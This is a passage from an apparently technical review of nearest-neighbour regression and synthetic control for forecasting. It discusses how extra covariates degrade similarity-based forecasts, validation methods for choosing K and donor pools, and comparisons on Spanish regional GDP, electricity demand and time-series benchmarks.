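| 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
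| 10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

The forecast is nearly exact with two covariates and almost completely wrong with ten. Its variance between samples peaks at five covariates and then falls, because with more covariates the forecast is close to zero in nearly every sample. A forecaster who judged the method by its low variance would think it worked well with ten covariates.

These numbers depend heavily on the outcome function and on the target, which the textbook design places at the hardest point to forecast. With ten covariates, the outcome is close to zero except near the centre. For a target drawn at random from the cube, copying the nearest case would therefore be almost perfect, and even forecasting zero every time would give a mean squared error below one millionth.

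Suppose instead that the outcome is exp(−8x₁²), so that only the first of the ten covariates matters. The nearest case is as far away as before, but most of that distance is in directions that don't affect the outcome. The average forecast at the centre is about 0.66, with a squared bias of about 0.12 and a variance of about 0.09. The total error is roughly a fifth of what it was when all ten mattered.

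In similarity weighting with a fixed bandwidth, irrelevant covariates mainly make the forecast noisier, whereas in nearest-neighbour regression with a fixed K they mainly increase its bias. With Gaussian weights and a bandwidth of 0.3, the forecast at the centre averages about 0.64 in a large file, however many irrelevant covariates there are, because their part of the weight is unrelated to the outcome and cancels out. But each one nearly halves the effective number of cases. With 1,000 past cases, that number falls from about 530 with one covariate to about 40 with five and about 2 with ten.

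### How fast contrast fades

Beyer and colleagues ran simulations because their theorem on distance concentration gives a limit but not how quickly distances approach it as covariates are added. They drew one million past cases and 1,000 targets, with up to 100 independent covariates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then averaged the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. The ratio was around 10 million with one covariate, around 10 with ten covariates and about 4 with twenty.

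They concluded that nearest neighbours can lose their meaning with as few as 10 to 15 covariates. That seems a little strong for their own data, since a case can still be distinguished from one ten times as far away. But few forecasters have a million past cases, and with a smaller file the nearest case is farther away and the ratio is lower.

Correlation between covariates kept the ratio from falling much in one simulation but not in another. In the second simulation, each covariate was half the previous one plus a new random part whose spread grew, and the ratio fell almost exactly as it did with independent covariates. In the third, two random numbers generated all the covariates, so the cases lay on a plane. Even with 100 covariates, the ratio stayed near its level for one or two.

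Real data fell between these extremes. Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each with 64 covariates summarising its colours. For 15 per cent of targets, at least half the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. With 64 independent uniform covariates, this would be true of practically every target, because a typical case would be only about 1.5 times as far away as the nearest.

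That last figure comes from He and colleagues' approximation for relative contrast, which is the mean distance divided by the nearest distance. They checked it against simulated uniform data, averaging over 100 targets, and found it close except with very few covariates, where squared distances are not approximately normal. A larger file raised the contrast, but more slowly with 60 covariates than with 30.

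### Covariates that add less and less

Vandaele and colleagues used simulations to test how often noise changes the ranking of neighbours. They simulated a target, a correct neighbour identical to it, and a rival, and added random noise to every covariate of all three. Before the noise was added, the rival differed from the target by k^(−1/α) on the kth covariate. Each new covariate therefore does less to separate the two candidates, as is similarly the case when a forecaster adds the most useful covariates first. The difference shrinks more slowly when α is larger.

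With d covariates, the rival's true squared distance grows roughly as d^(1 − 2/α). Rankings become reliable if this distance grows faster than √d, and random if it grows more slowly. The growth rate is √d when α = 4, so adding covariates eventually helps if α is above 4 and hurts if it is below 4.

Vandaele and colleagues ran simulations for six values of α, with up to 10,000 covariates and 5,000 draws of noise distributed uniformly between −1.25 and 1.25. The results agreed with the predicted limits. The table gives the chance of ranking the correct neighbour first, calculated from their formula for the same noise distribution.

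| α | 100 covariates | 10,000 covariates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| 6 | 94% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The change at α = 4 is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many covariates. At α = 3, the correct neighbour still comes first about 57 per cent of the time with a million covariates. A forecaster with 100 covariates would see a moderate difference in accuracy between α = 3 and α = 6, and might not notice that adding more covariates would help in one case and hurt in the other.

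Vandaele and colleagues tested six dimension-reduction methods on 25 points along a line, and for five of them the change also came at α = 4. In a separate test, they placed 25 points in each of two groups and used spectral clustering, which reduces the dimensions and then looks for groups. It separated the groups perfectly at α = 5 and made a few mistakes at α = 4. At α = 3, the groups it found became increasingly meaningless as covariates were added.

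At α = 3, increasing the number of points along the line from 25 to 50 and 100 delayed the decline of three of the six methods, but it made UMAP, a popular method for visualising high-dimensional data, consistently worse. No theorem yet connects the ranking of neighbours to the performance of these methods, and a straight line with evenly spaced points is about the simplest structure on which to test them.

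### Neighbours against weighted averages

Abadie and L'Hour compared nearest-neighbour regression with a weighted average on the same forecasts, which none of the experiments above does. The comparison is in an early draft of their paper on penalised synthetic control, a version of the method that penalises the use of distant donors. Each of their 1,000 runs had ten targets, with covariates spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The donors' covariates ranged from 0 to 1, with high values more common than low ones. To generate the outcome, they raised each covariate to a power r, summed the results, rescaled the sum to have a variance of one among the targets, and added noise with a variance of one.

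The outcome is linear when r = 1, which favours synthetic control, and curves upwards when r = 1.8. The table gives the root mean squared error of single forecasts with 20 donors. No method can get this error below 1 because of the target's own noise.

| Method | 2 covariates, r = 1 | 2 covariates, r = 1.8 | 4 covariates, r = 1 | 4 covariates, r = 1.8 | 6 covariates, r = 1 | 6 covariates, r = 1.8 |
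|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, K = 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| Nearest neighbours, K tuned | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Synthetic control, no penalty | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| Synthetic control, penalty near zero | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| Synthetic control, penalty tuned | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.71 |

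Abadie and L'Hour tuned the number of neighbours, K, and the synthetic control penalty on outcomes from one earlier period. Every method got worse as they added covariates, but the nearest-neighbour method worsened faster. With a linear outcome, the gap between tuned nearest neighbours and unpenalised synthetic control grew from 0.07 with two covariates to 0.18 with six. Tuning the penalty did slightly worse than fixing it near zero in every setting, probably because outcomes from a single period are noisy.

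Unpenalised synthetic control did best with two covariates, partly because it averaged away more noise. With two covariates, most targets lie inside the donors' convex hull, where many sets of weights match the target exactly, and the solutions gave weight to about 12 of the 20 donors on average. A penalty near zero instead selects the closest donors that can be combined to match the target, and it used only two or three. With six covariates, most targets lie outside the hull, which leaves little choice of weights. Both versions then used about four donors and had nearly identical errors.

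Curvature hardly changed the ranking for single forecasts, because the noise from relying on one neighbour outweighed the advantage of its closeness. It did change the ranking for the average error over the ten targets, where noise partly cancels. With six covariates and r = 1, the bias of this average was 0.95 for the single nearest neighbour (K = 1) and 0.90 for unpenalised synthetic control. With r = 1.8, the figures were 0.97 and 1.02. At r = 1.8, the single nearest neighbour also had the smallest bias of the five methods with two and four covariates, as well as with six. Theory predicts this trade-off between extrapolation and interpolation error.

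More donors narrowed some of the differences. With 40 donors, two covariates and r = 1, tuned nearest neighbours had an error of 1.26, against 1.20 for unpenalised synthetic control and 1.27 with the penalty near zero. With four covariates, nearest neighbours were again clearly worse, with an error of 1.47 against 1.34 for unpenalised synthetic control and 1.35 with the penalty near zero.

Abadie and L'Hour also corrected each forecast for the remaining mismatch in covariates, using a quadratic regression to estimate its effect. With 20 donors, six covariates and r = 1, the correction cut the bias of unpenalised synthetic control's average from 0.90 to 0.01. But it raised the error of single forecasts from 1.64 to 2.52, because 20 donors are too few to fit such a regression well. With 40 donors and four covariates, it lowered that error slightly, from 1.34 to 1.30.

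For r = 1, forecasting the plain mean of all 20 donors would give an error of about 1.8 with two covariates and 2.3 with six, so using similarity helped throughout. But always forecasting the targets' true average outcome, if it were known, would give an error of 1.41, which is lower than that of every method in the table with four or more covariates.

The design makes extra covariates especially harmful. Every covariate matters equally, and the donors are too high on all of them, so the mismatches add up instead of cancelling. The design includes no irrelevant covariates, and no covariate changes the effect of another. The curve at r = 1.8 is fairly gentle, so the results don't show how synthetic control would perform with an outcome that rises and falls several times between donors.

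Che and colleagues used more varied outcome functions to test caliper synthetic matching, which fits synthetic control weights only among donors near each target. They compared it with copying the single nearest neighbour and with several kinds of statistical model. The three standard simulated datasets had 4, 6 and 10 covariates and roughly 500, 250 and 650 donors, respectively. They estimated an average effect over many targets, so errors in individual forecasts could partly cancel.

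Che and colleagues' method tended to beat the single nearest neighbour. With four and six covariates, it did nearly as well as complex machine-learning models, but it fell behind them with ten. Che and colleagues explain that the models can extend a trend into regions without donors, which helps in these datasets because few covariates interact. The datasets also differ in size and outcome function, so the extra covariates may not be the only reason the method fell behind.

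Che and colleagues also built a dataset in which such trends are misleading. It had 100 targets, 550 donors and two covariates whose interaction drove the outcome. Most of the donors were in different parts of the covariate space from the targets. Their method performed well on this dataset, even against machine learning. They present it as an illustration of when local matching should work, not as evidence of how it performs in general.

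## Learning K from data and choosing donors by judgement

Forecasters usually choose K by finding the value that would have given the smallest errors in the past, and choose a donor pool using their knowledge of the subject. Some instead choose K by judgement or the donor pool by past errors. Past errors are a good guide to K when there are plenty of them, but a poor guide to the donor pool when a donor should be excluded because of a future event, such as a new tax that will change the donor's outcome but not the target's.

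### K, the pool and the donors that get weight

K and the size of the donor pool are easily confused with the number of donors that receive positive weight. That number equals K in nearest-neighbour regression, but in synthetic control it results from the optimisation and isn't set directly.

A synthetic control usually gives weight to only a few donors. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a study of how reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's GDP per person. The donor pool had 16 industrialised countries, but only five got any weight: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09).

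If the target lies outside the donors' convex hull, the number of donors with weight is normally no larger than the number of covariates. This is because the solution lies on a side of the hull, and a side normally has only as many corners as there are covariates. The West German study used six covariates.

The Californian tobacco study had 38 states in the donor pool and seven covariates. *Synthetic Control* counts the faces of the hull and finds that only 34 states are corners of the hull and only 25 of those face California. The remaining 13 of the 38 states would get no weight, whatever positive importance the researcher gave each covariate. Five states received all the weight, with more than half going to Utah and Nevada together.

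With few donors, people who know the subject can judge whether the comparison is plausible. Abadie therefore sees an advantage in matching West Germany on its average GDP over ten years instead of on ten yearly values, since fewer covariates mean fewer donors. But a weight of zero doesn't show that a donor is irrelevant. When Abadie and Shang used West German covariate values from the 1970s and set each covariate's importance by how well the result fitted the 1980s, Australia replaced the Netherlands among the donors.

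Using fewer covariates can also make the weights less concentrated. In *Forward Selected Synthetic Control*, Greathouse (2025) reran the Californian study with only three covariates (cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988) and found that the weights were no longer concentrated on a few states. This is probably because California lies inside the donors' hull on those covariates, where many sets of weights match it exactly. The programme's estimated effect grew from 19.0 to 22.9 fewer packs per person a year.

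### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets aside one past case at a time. The forecaster predicts each case from its K nearest neighbours among the others, and chooses the K with the lowest average squared error.

This works because a case's own noise is unrelated to the noise in its neighbours' outcomes. The expected value of the average is then

σ² + MSE(K)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and MSE(K) is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the regression function. The noise variance is the same for every K, so on average the score ranks the values of K correctly. In any one file, chance can still favour a slightly wrong K.

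Azadkia (2019), in *Optimal Choice of k for k-Nearest Neighbor Regression*, proved that K can be learned from data with little added error. With high probability, the learned K's mean squared error exceeds the best K's by at most a constant times √(log n / n), where n is the number of past cases. The constant depends on the noise and the number of covariates, but not on the smoothness of the regression function, which the forecaster doesn't know.

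With 1,000 cases and the constant set to one, the bound is 0.08. With ten covariates, the error at the best K is around 0.5 on the same scale, so a poor choice of K adds little to it. With one covariate, the error is about 0.02, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

Azadkia treats the covariates as fixed and assumes that the noise is independent, has the same distribution for every case and rarely takes extreme values. The stated rate also requires the average squared value of the regression function to stay bounded as the file grows, which rules out a series that keeps trending upwards. The theorem concerns the average error at the recorded cases, so a single target in a sparse region may need a different K.

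Taken literally, leave-one-out requires n separate fits for each K. Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, showed that one is enough. The forecaster fits K + 1 neighbours to the full file, with each case counted as its own nearest neighbour, and multiplies the mean squared error of that fit by

((K + 1)/K)²

Suppose a case has an outcome of 10 and its two nearest neighbours average 16. Averaging the case with those two neighbours gives a fit of (10 + 16 + 16)/3 = 14, which misses the case's outcome by 4. Multiplying that error by 3/2 gives 6, the error of forecasting the case from the two neighbours alone. The score uses squared errors, so the multiplier is squared too. With K neighbours besides the case itself, the squared multiplier is (1 + 1/K)², which is 4 at K = 1 and 1.21 at K = 10. It corrects for the understatement of error that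 comes from letting each case help to forecast itself.

The formula is exact only if there are no ties in distance. Kanagawa broke this condition on purpose by using a single covariate with many repeated values. On a diabetes dataset, the shortcut and the full calculation still both gave K = 17. On a wine dataset, the shortcut gave 17 and the full calculation gave 21, a difference that would hardly change the forecasts.

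*Minimum discrepancy principle strategy for choosing k in k-NN regression* (Averyanov and Celisse, 2020) gives another way to choose K from the fit to past cases. When each case counts as its own neighbour, the expected mean squared error of the fit is σ² plus the squared bias minus the variance of the forecast. This error equals σ² when the squared bias equals the variance, which is close to the best trade-off. The forecaster starts with K = n and lowers K until the error falls to σ². On artificial and real data, this method often did better than five-fold cross-validation or a single held-out set. Unlike leave-one-out, it requires an estimate of σ².

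### Keeping the future out of the test

Azadkia's assumption of independent noise usually fails in time series. If a forecaster removes June 2015 from monthly electricity demand data, its nearest neighbours may well be May and July 2015, because demand and temperature change slowly. Whatever the covariates leave out, such as a busy spell at a steelworks, probably affected all three months. May and July then predict June better than any donor could predict a future month.

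A made-up case shows how correlated noise distorts the choice of K. Ignoring bias, suppose the noise has a variance of one, with a correlation of 0.6 between successive months and 0.36 between months two apart. The removed month's two nearest neighbours are the months just before and after it, and the remaining neighbours come from unrelated periods.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
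| Leave-one-out score | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Expected squared error of a forecast a year ahead | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

Leave-one-out validation selects K = 2 and estimates its error at a third of the true value. In a forecast a year ahead, no donor's outcome is close in time to the target's, and K = 10 is clearly better. The leak from donors close in time is even worse when outcomes overlap. If the outcome is total demand over the next twelve months, two successive cases share eleven of those months.

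Rolling-origin validation avoids the leak because each trial forecast uses only what the forecaster could have known on the forecast date, called the origin. For a January 2020 forecast of demand a year later, the latest possible donor is January 2019, because the outcomes of later cases weren't yet known. The forecaster records the squared error for each K, moves the origin forward and repeats the trial, then averages the errors for each K.

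This gives far fewer errors to average. If forecast errors are normal and independent, the standard error of an average of m squared errors is √(2/m) times its expected value, which is 14 per cent for 100 errors and 63 per cent for five. Comparisons between values of K are somewhat more precise, because the same surprises affect them all. Using earlier origins gives more errors to average, but Kellogg and colleagues prefer later ones, which are more like the period to be forecast and leave more data for each fit. The K that was best for the smaller past files may also be a little too low for the full file.

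Synthetic control can suffer from the same leak when researchers use past outcomes to decide how important each covariate is. In the Californian study, three of the years used to test the fit also served as covariates. Removing those three years barely changed the weights, but this isn't very reassuring because, as *Synthetic Control* points out, cigarette sales are so strongly correlated from year to year that any combination of states that fits the other sixteen years will fit these three "almost automatically". For West Germany, Abadie and Shang instead took all the covariates from the 1970s and all the test outcomes from the 1980s.

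A test on later dates can also expose donors that fit only by coincidence. Two unrelated series that both drift may move together for decades, and Liu and Xu (2026) stress in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* that a longer history doesn't remove the problem. They split the target's series into a part that the donors reproduce and a smooth remainder that they forecast from its own past, and they use rolling-origin validation to set the division. For Hong Kong's GDP per person around its return to China in 1997, this led to an intermediate division, and the method was more accurate on held-out dates than the alternatives they tried.

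### What judgement adds

*Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for reviewing studies, distinguishes between removing donors from the pool because they experienced a similar policy or some other shock at the time and removing them because they differ too much from the target.

The Californian study illustrates the first reason. The researchers excluded states that introduced large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes substantially during the study period. A state that raised its tax in 1993 could match California perfectly up to 1988, so the researchers had to know about the tax to identify that state as a bad donor. Forecasters working in real time know less about the future, but they may know that a state has announced a tax or that a factory is about to close.

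The second reason is partly interpolation error, which can be large when the outcome follows a curve and the donors are far apart, and partly the small number of past periods in many studies. Abadie considers a model in which outcomes depend on some unmeasured traits. Donors can reproduce the target's past because their average matches it on those traits, or because their random fluctuations happen to offset a mismatch, in which case the fit won't last. Abadie's limit on the resulting bias rises with the number of donors and falls with the number of past periods, provided the fit to the past is good.

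Suppose outcomes rise or fall at random in each of five past periods. On average, one unrelated donor in 32 will match the target's pattern exactly. A pool of 16 will probably contain no such donor, but a pool of 320 will contain about ten, and nothing in those five periods distinguishes them from truly similar donors. With 20 past periods, the chance that an unrelated donor matches is about one in a million. *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (Greathouse, Bayani and Coupet, 2023) lists several published studies with many more donors than periods, including one with 327 donors and 10 periods and another with 345 donors and 20 periods.

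Judgement helps in choosing donors because it draws on information outside the dataset. An economist knows that Austria and West Germany had similar industries and traded heavily with each other, and can rule out countries whose growth was similar for a few years only by coincidence. Abadie advises choosing each donor "judiciously" and calls including donors that the analyst considers unsuitable "a recipe for bias".

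### Objections to choosing by hand

Greathouse and colleagues object that such choices are often arbitrary. To evaluate a new mathematics curriculum at one school, for instance, a researcher might admit only donor schools in communities with median incomes above $70,000. The researcher would find it hard to justify $70,000 over $80,000, or to say whether schools in neighbouring states should count. With little formal guidance, two careful researchers may choose different pools and get different results.

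Discretion also lets a researcher try several pools and report the one that gives the result they like best. Synthetic control offers some protection because, as Abadie notes, researchers can fix the weights before they see the outcomes of interest. They can fix the pool at the same time, and they can also report how the result changes when they leave out the donors with the most weight, which is another item on the checklist.

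Researchers can't always choose donors by judgement. One study of hotel prices in Barcelona had 82 other European markets as potential donors. A researcher might have wanted to keep only Mediterranean cities, but the booking company had anonymised the markets and supplied no covariates.

The researcher may also exclude a donor that would have helped. In the made-up electricity example, synthetic control reached the correct forecast of 504 GWh partly by giving weight to month C, the month farthest from the target. A forecaster who insisted on similar months might have dropped month C. The best fit would then put all the weight on month A, and the forecast would rise to 520 GWh.

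### Choosing the pool from data

One data-driven rule keeps the K nearest cases as the pool and then fits synthetic control weights among them. Petrillo, Valdenegro and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Cost of Informal Care with a Novel Two-Stage Approach*, used it to estimate how much income people in the UK lose when they start caring for a relative or friend. For each carer, they took the 10 most similar people who never became carers, judged by earlier income and characteristics such as age, sex, education and household size. K is the size of the pool, and between one and ten of its members may get weight.

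Petrillo and colleagues set K = 10 because the fit to incomes before caring began was best for pools of 5 to 10 and got worse as the pool grew. This is odd, because a larger pool allows every combination that a smaller one does, so the best overall match can't get worse. Either the larger pools matched other characteristics better at the expense of income, or the software missed the best solution. They got similar results with other algorithms and tentatively suggest that real populations are more complex than their simulated ones, in which larger pools tended to reduce the error. They recommend that other researchers repeat the check on their own data, but it measures fit to the past, so it doesn't show which K would forecast best.

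Forward selection builds the pool one donor at a time. Greathouse's version starts with the donor whose past outcomes are closest to the target's. It then adds the donor that most improves the synthetic control fit, and repeats this step until every donor is in. Finally, it keeps the set with the smallest past error. For California, it selected 17 of the 38 states, and only six of those got positive weight. The estimated effect was 19.5 fewer packs per person a year, close to the original 19.0.

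This version doesn't really restrict the pool. An added donor can always get zero weight, so the error on the fitted dates never rises as donors are added, and the set with the smallest error fits as well as all 38 states. To guard against accidental matches, the forecaster has to decide when to stop adding donors by looking at errors on dates that the fit didn't use. The original method used cross-validation for this, which Greathouse had not yet added.

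Greathouse and colleagues tested two rules that limit the donor pool. The first is forward selection by ordinary regression, with a penalty for each extra donor that determines when to stop adding them. The second smooths each donor's past outcomes, summarises them in a few numbers, sorts the donors into clusters and keeps the target's cluster. Both rules need only past outcomes, so researchers can use them even on Barcelona's anonymous markets. *ClusterSC* (2025) also keeps only the target's cluster, on the grounds that every extra donor adds noise to the fit. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) chooses the donors and their weights in a single step.

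It is mostly out of habit that forecasters learn K from data and pick the donor pool by hand. A forecaster who always uses K = 5 has chosen K by judgement, while one who keeps the donors in the target's cluster has let the data choose the pool. The same forecast can combine both kinds of choice, and a researcher who uses a clustering rule should still first remove any donors affected by the event.

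### Thirteen Spanish regions

Kellogg and colleagues compared a learned K with synthetic control on data first used to estimate what terrorism cost the Basque Country. The data cover GDP per person in 17 Spanish regions from 1955 to 1997, and terrorism began to affect the Basque economy around 1970. The researchers pretended that terrorism had also affected other regions from 1970 and forecast each one's GDP from then to 1997, using the remaining regions as donors. Since it had not affected them, any gap between forecast and outcome counts as forecast error. They left out the Balearic Islands, Extremadura and Madrid because synthetic control fitted the earlier data badly there. This left 13 regions, and including the other three did not materially change the ranking of the methods.

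Nearest-neighbour regression, which they call matching, could use any K from 1 to 10. Their combined estimator is a weighted average of the two forecasts:

φ × (nearest-neighbour forecast) + (1 − φ) × (synthetic control forecast)

They chose K and the share φ separately for each region by rolling-origin validation, using five trial forecasts, or folds. The first used data from 1960 to 1964 to forecast 1965, and the last used data from 1960 to 1968 to forecast 1969. For a given K, let g be the nearest-neighbour forecast minus the synthetic control forecast in a fold, and e the true outcome minus the synthetic control forecast. The best φ is the sum of g × e over the folds divided by the sum of g², cut off at zero and one. The nearest-neighbour forecast therefore gets a large share only if moving towards it would have corrected synthetic control's past errors.

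The table gives the root mean squared error for each region, in 1986 US dollars per person.

| Region | Synthetic control | Nearest neighbours | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andalusia | 501 | 551 | 512 |
| Aragon | 133 | 252 | 145 |
| Asturias | 903 | 709 | 787 |
| Canary Islands | 271 | 227 | 199 |
| Cantabria | 116 | 556 | 131 |
| Castile and León | 81 | 274 | 82 |
| Castile-La Mancha | 378 | 328 | 271 |
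| Catalonia | 252 | 1,351 | 268 |
| Valencia | 259 | 174 | 171 |
| Galicia | 105 | 422 | 99 |
| Murcia | 329 | 300 | 307 |
| Navarre | 230 | 1,034 | 230 |
| Rioja | 202 | 267 | 187 |
| Average | 289 | 496 | 261 |
| Median | 252 | 328 | 199 |

The combined estimator had the lowest average error, $261, or 4.3 per cent of Basque GDP per person in 1969. Synthetic control averaged $289 and nearest neighbours $496. Catalonia and Navarre account for about 70 per cent of the gap between those two methods. In Catalonia, the nearest neighbours had already missed GDP by about $1,300 a year before 1970, so a forecaster would have had ample warning of a large error. Elsewhere the two methods' errors were closer, and nearest neighbours did better than synthetic control in five regions.

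A good fit to the past did not guarantee a good forecast. Synthetic control fitted the years before 1970 best in Andalusia and Cantabria, but its later error was $501 in Andalusia and $116 in Cantabria.

Kellogg and colleagues also calculated the error that each method would have had with the best settings in hindsight. For the combined estimator, the average error would have fallen by 34 per cent, to $173. In Castile-La Mancha, the error would have fallen from $271 to $87, so validation missed a good combination. In Navarre, no K or φ would have improved on the $230 achieved. These figures exaggerate what better validation could gain, because settings chosen in hindsight also benefit from luck. For nearest neighbours alone, the best K in hindsight would have given an average error of $302, still slightly worse than synthetic control, which had nothing to tune in this comparison.

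Validation unsurprisingly missed some good settings, since it relied on five one-year-ahead forecast errors per region, taken from overlapping stretches of data, whereas the real task was to forecast up to 28 years ahead. Kellogg and colleagues tried validating on longer forecasts, which gave slightly higher errors, but with only 15 years of data before 1970 they couldn't test that approach properly.

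The comparison also reflects how the methods weighted covariates, not only how they weighted donors. Synthetic control used covariate importances from the original Basque study, while nearest-neighbour regression only standardised each covariate. Penalised synthetic control, which discourages distant donors, had an average error of $300 with the original importances and $526 with standardised covariates. Nearest neighbours might also have done much better with a distance that reflected which covariates predict GDP.

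Thirteen regions are too few to establish a difference as small as $28. The combined estimator beat synthetic control in seven regions, lost in five and tied in one. Asturias, Castile-La Mancha, Valencia and the Canary Islands account for all of its advantage, and in the other nine regions the two methods differ by about $1 on average. The standard error of the $28 difference would be about $14 if the regions were independent, but they share donors and went through the same national booms and recessions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The results support using validation to limit the damage from a bad method, because the combined estimator gave little or no weight to nearest neighbours where they failed badly. It also did better in simulations based on the same data, though Kellogg and colleagues say that synthetic control may be preferable when a few hidden factors drive the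 differences between regions.

For the Basque Country, validation gave φ = 0, so the combined estimator was identical to synthetic control, with 85 per cent of the weight on Catalonia and 15 per cent on Madrid. It implied that terrorism cost $580 per person a year. For nearest neighbours alone, validation gave K = 2, with Catalonia and Cantabria as donors. The resulting forecast implied that terrorism had raised incomes by $331 a year. Before 1970, the average of these two donors had differed from Basque GDP by $782, compared with $94 for synthetic control.

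## Tests on real forecasting data

On real series, plain nearest-neighbour regression can be nearly as accurate as a large neural network, but its accuracy varies widely between datasets. Weighting neighbours by distance usually improves on weighting them equally by only a few per cent, less than a forecaster can gain from a better donor pool or better preparation of the series. Learning the distance measure from past outcomes finds clearly better neighbours but has improved the final forecasts much less.

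### Neighbours against a pre-trained model

Gao and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour regression with MOMENT, a 2024 neural network pretrained on a large collection of time series. The covariates were the values at the last 512 time steps before the forecast. The team used validation on past data to choose the number of neighbours, K, from eight values between 1 and 31. They chose between equal and distance-based weights, and between Manhattan and Euclidean distance, in the same way. A second version of the regression first compressed each 512-step window into 8 to 64 principal components, which are combinations of the original values that keep as much of their variation as possible.

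The long-horizon test used eight datasets, with forecasts 96 to 720 steps ahead (24 to 60 for the dataset on influenza-like illness). The mean squared error was 0.628 with the raw windows, 0.627 with the compressed ones and 0.617 for MOMENT. Discarding at least seven-eighths of the covariates made almost no difference to the error.

The short-horizon test used yearly, quarterly and monthly series from two forecasting competitions, M3 and M4. Its error measure, sMAPE, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, and runs from 0 to 200 per cent. When the donors came from one competition and the targets from the other, the error was 27.2 for raw windows, 27.4 for compressed windows and 14.5 for MOMENT. Neighbours did worse on the M4 targets, where the error averaged 34.1, than on the M3 targets, where it averaged 20.3. M3 is much smaller than M4, so the M4 targets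 had far fewer donors.

When donors and targets came from the same group of series, the raw-window error fell from 27.2 to 16.2. The method and the range of settings were the same, so most of the excess error in the first test probably came from unsuitable donors.

### How single datasets drive the averages

The near tie in the long-horizon test depends on the choice of datasets and error measure. The table gives each dataset's error, averaged over its four horizons. The four ETT datasets record the temperature of electricity transformers.

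| Dataset | Squared error: neighbours | Squared error: MOMENT | Absolute error: neighbours | Absolute error: MOMENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| ETTh1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| ETTh2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| ETTm1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| ETTm2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Influenza-like illness | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Electricity | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
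| Traffic | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Influenza alone contributes more than half of both squared-error averages. Without it, neighbours have a slightly lower average error than MOMENT, at 0.306 against 0.312. If Weather is left out as well, MOMENT's is lower again, at 0.326 against 0.349. The neighbours' squared error on Electricity is three times MOMENT's, a gap that is not visible in the overall average.

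Neighbours have lower squared error on six of the eight datasets but higher absolute error on six, and their average absolute error is 17 per cent higher. One possible reason is that an average of several donors tends to stay near the middle of the range. It seldom misses by a very large amount, which squared error penalises most, but it is also seldom very close.

The two sets of figures may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues copied MOMENT's figures from its 2024 paper instead of running the model again. On Weather, 192 steps ahead, the neighbours' squared error is 0.002 and MOMENT's is 0.197. A hundredfold gap is hard to attribute to the method, and suggests that the two errors cover different variables or use different scales. The near tie is therefore weak evidence that neighbours match MOMENT, and it provides no evidence about newer models.

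### Equal and unequal weights on the same data

Changing only the weights is a fairer way to judge them. Dudek and Pełka did this for monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries, forecasting all twelve months of 2014. The first column of results gives the mean absolute percentage error when the forecaster rescales the predicted shape using the recent level and spread of demand. The second gives the error when exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent observations more weight, forecasts the level and spread.

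| Weights | Recent level and spread | Forecast level and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, K neighbours | 5.19 | 4.58 |
| Falling with distance, K neighbours | 4.99 | 4.47 |
| Fuzzy neighbourhood | 4.88 | 4.40 |
| Kernel (Nadaraya–Watson) | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| Regression neural network | 5.01 | 4.38 |

The last three models are forms of Gaussian similarity weighting over the whole file. Unequal weights lowered the error by 3 to 6 per cent in the first column, while forecasting the level and spread lowered it by 10 to 13 per cent. Dudek and Pełka found no significant difference between the five models in the second column.

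Dudek and Pełka use the same weight formula for the fuzzy neighbourhood model and the regression neural network, with one bandwidth for all cases. The two models' errors still differ by 0.13 points in the first column, presumably because of tuning or software, so differences of about that size between the other models are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

Exponential smoothing alone had a mean error of 5.05 per cent, and the similarity models were only slightly more accurate unless they were combined with it. Their advantage was clearer in the median error, where the basic similarity models scored 2.84 to 3.11 per cent and exponential smoothing 3.50. The means and medians differ so much partly because of Montenegro, where recorded demand in two months of 2013 was about twice the usual level and every model's error exceeded 25 per cent. An error that large in one country adds at least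 0.7 points to an average over 35 countries.

The choice of weights mattered more in the network model of Liu and colleagues, where the donors are neighbouring series, weighted in proportion to distance raised to the power −a. They used satellite measurements of ground movement at 220 points around the Brumadinho tailings dam, which collapsed in January 2019. The measurements covered 44 dates, twelve days apart, and the researchers forecast each of the last ten from the dates before it. They measured distance by how much the overall distribution of recorded values differed between two points, and used geography only to choose which points counted as neighbours.

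| Weights on neighbouring points | Average squared error, summed over points (10⁻³ m²) |
|---|---|
| No neighbours, only each point's own past | 3.70 |
| Equal (a = 0) | 3.70 |
| Reciprocal distance (a = 1) | 3.70 |
| Estimated exponent (a ≈ 12 to 13) | 3.49 |
| Nearest neighbour only (a → ∞) | 3.66 |

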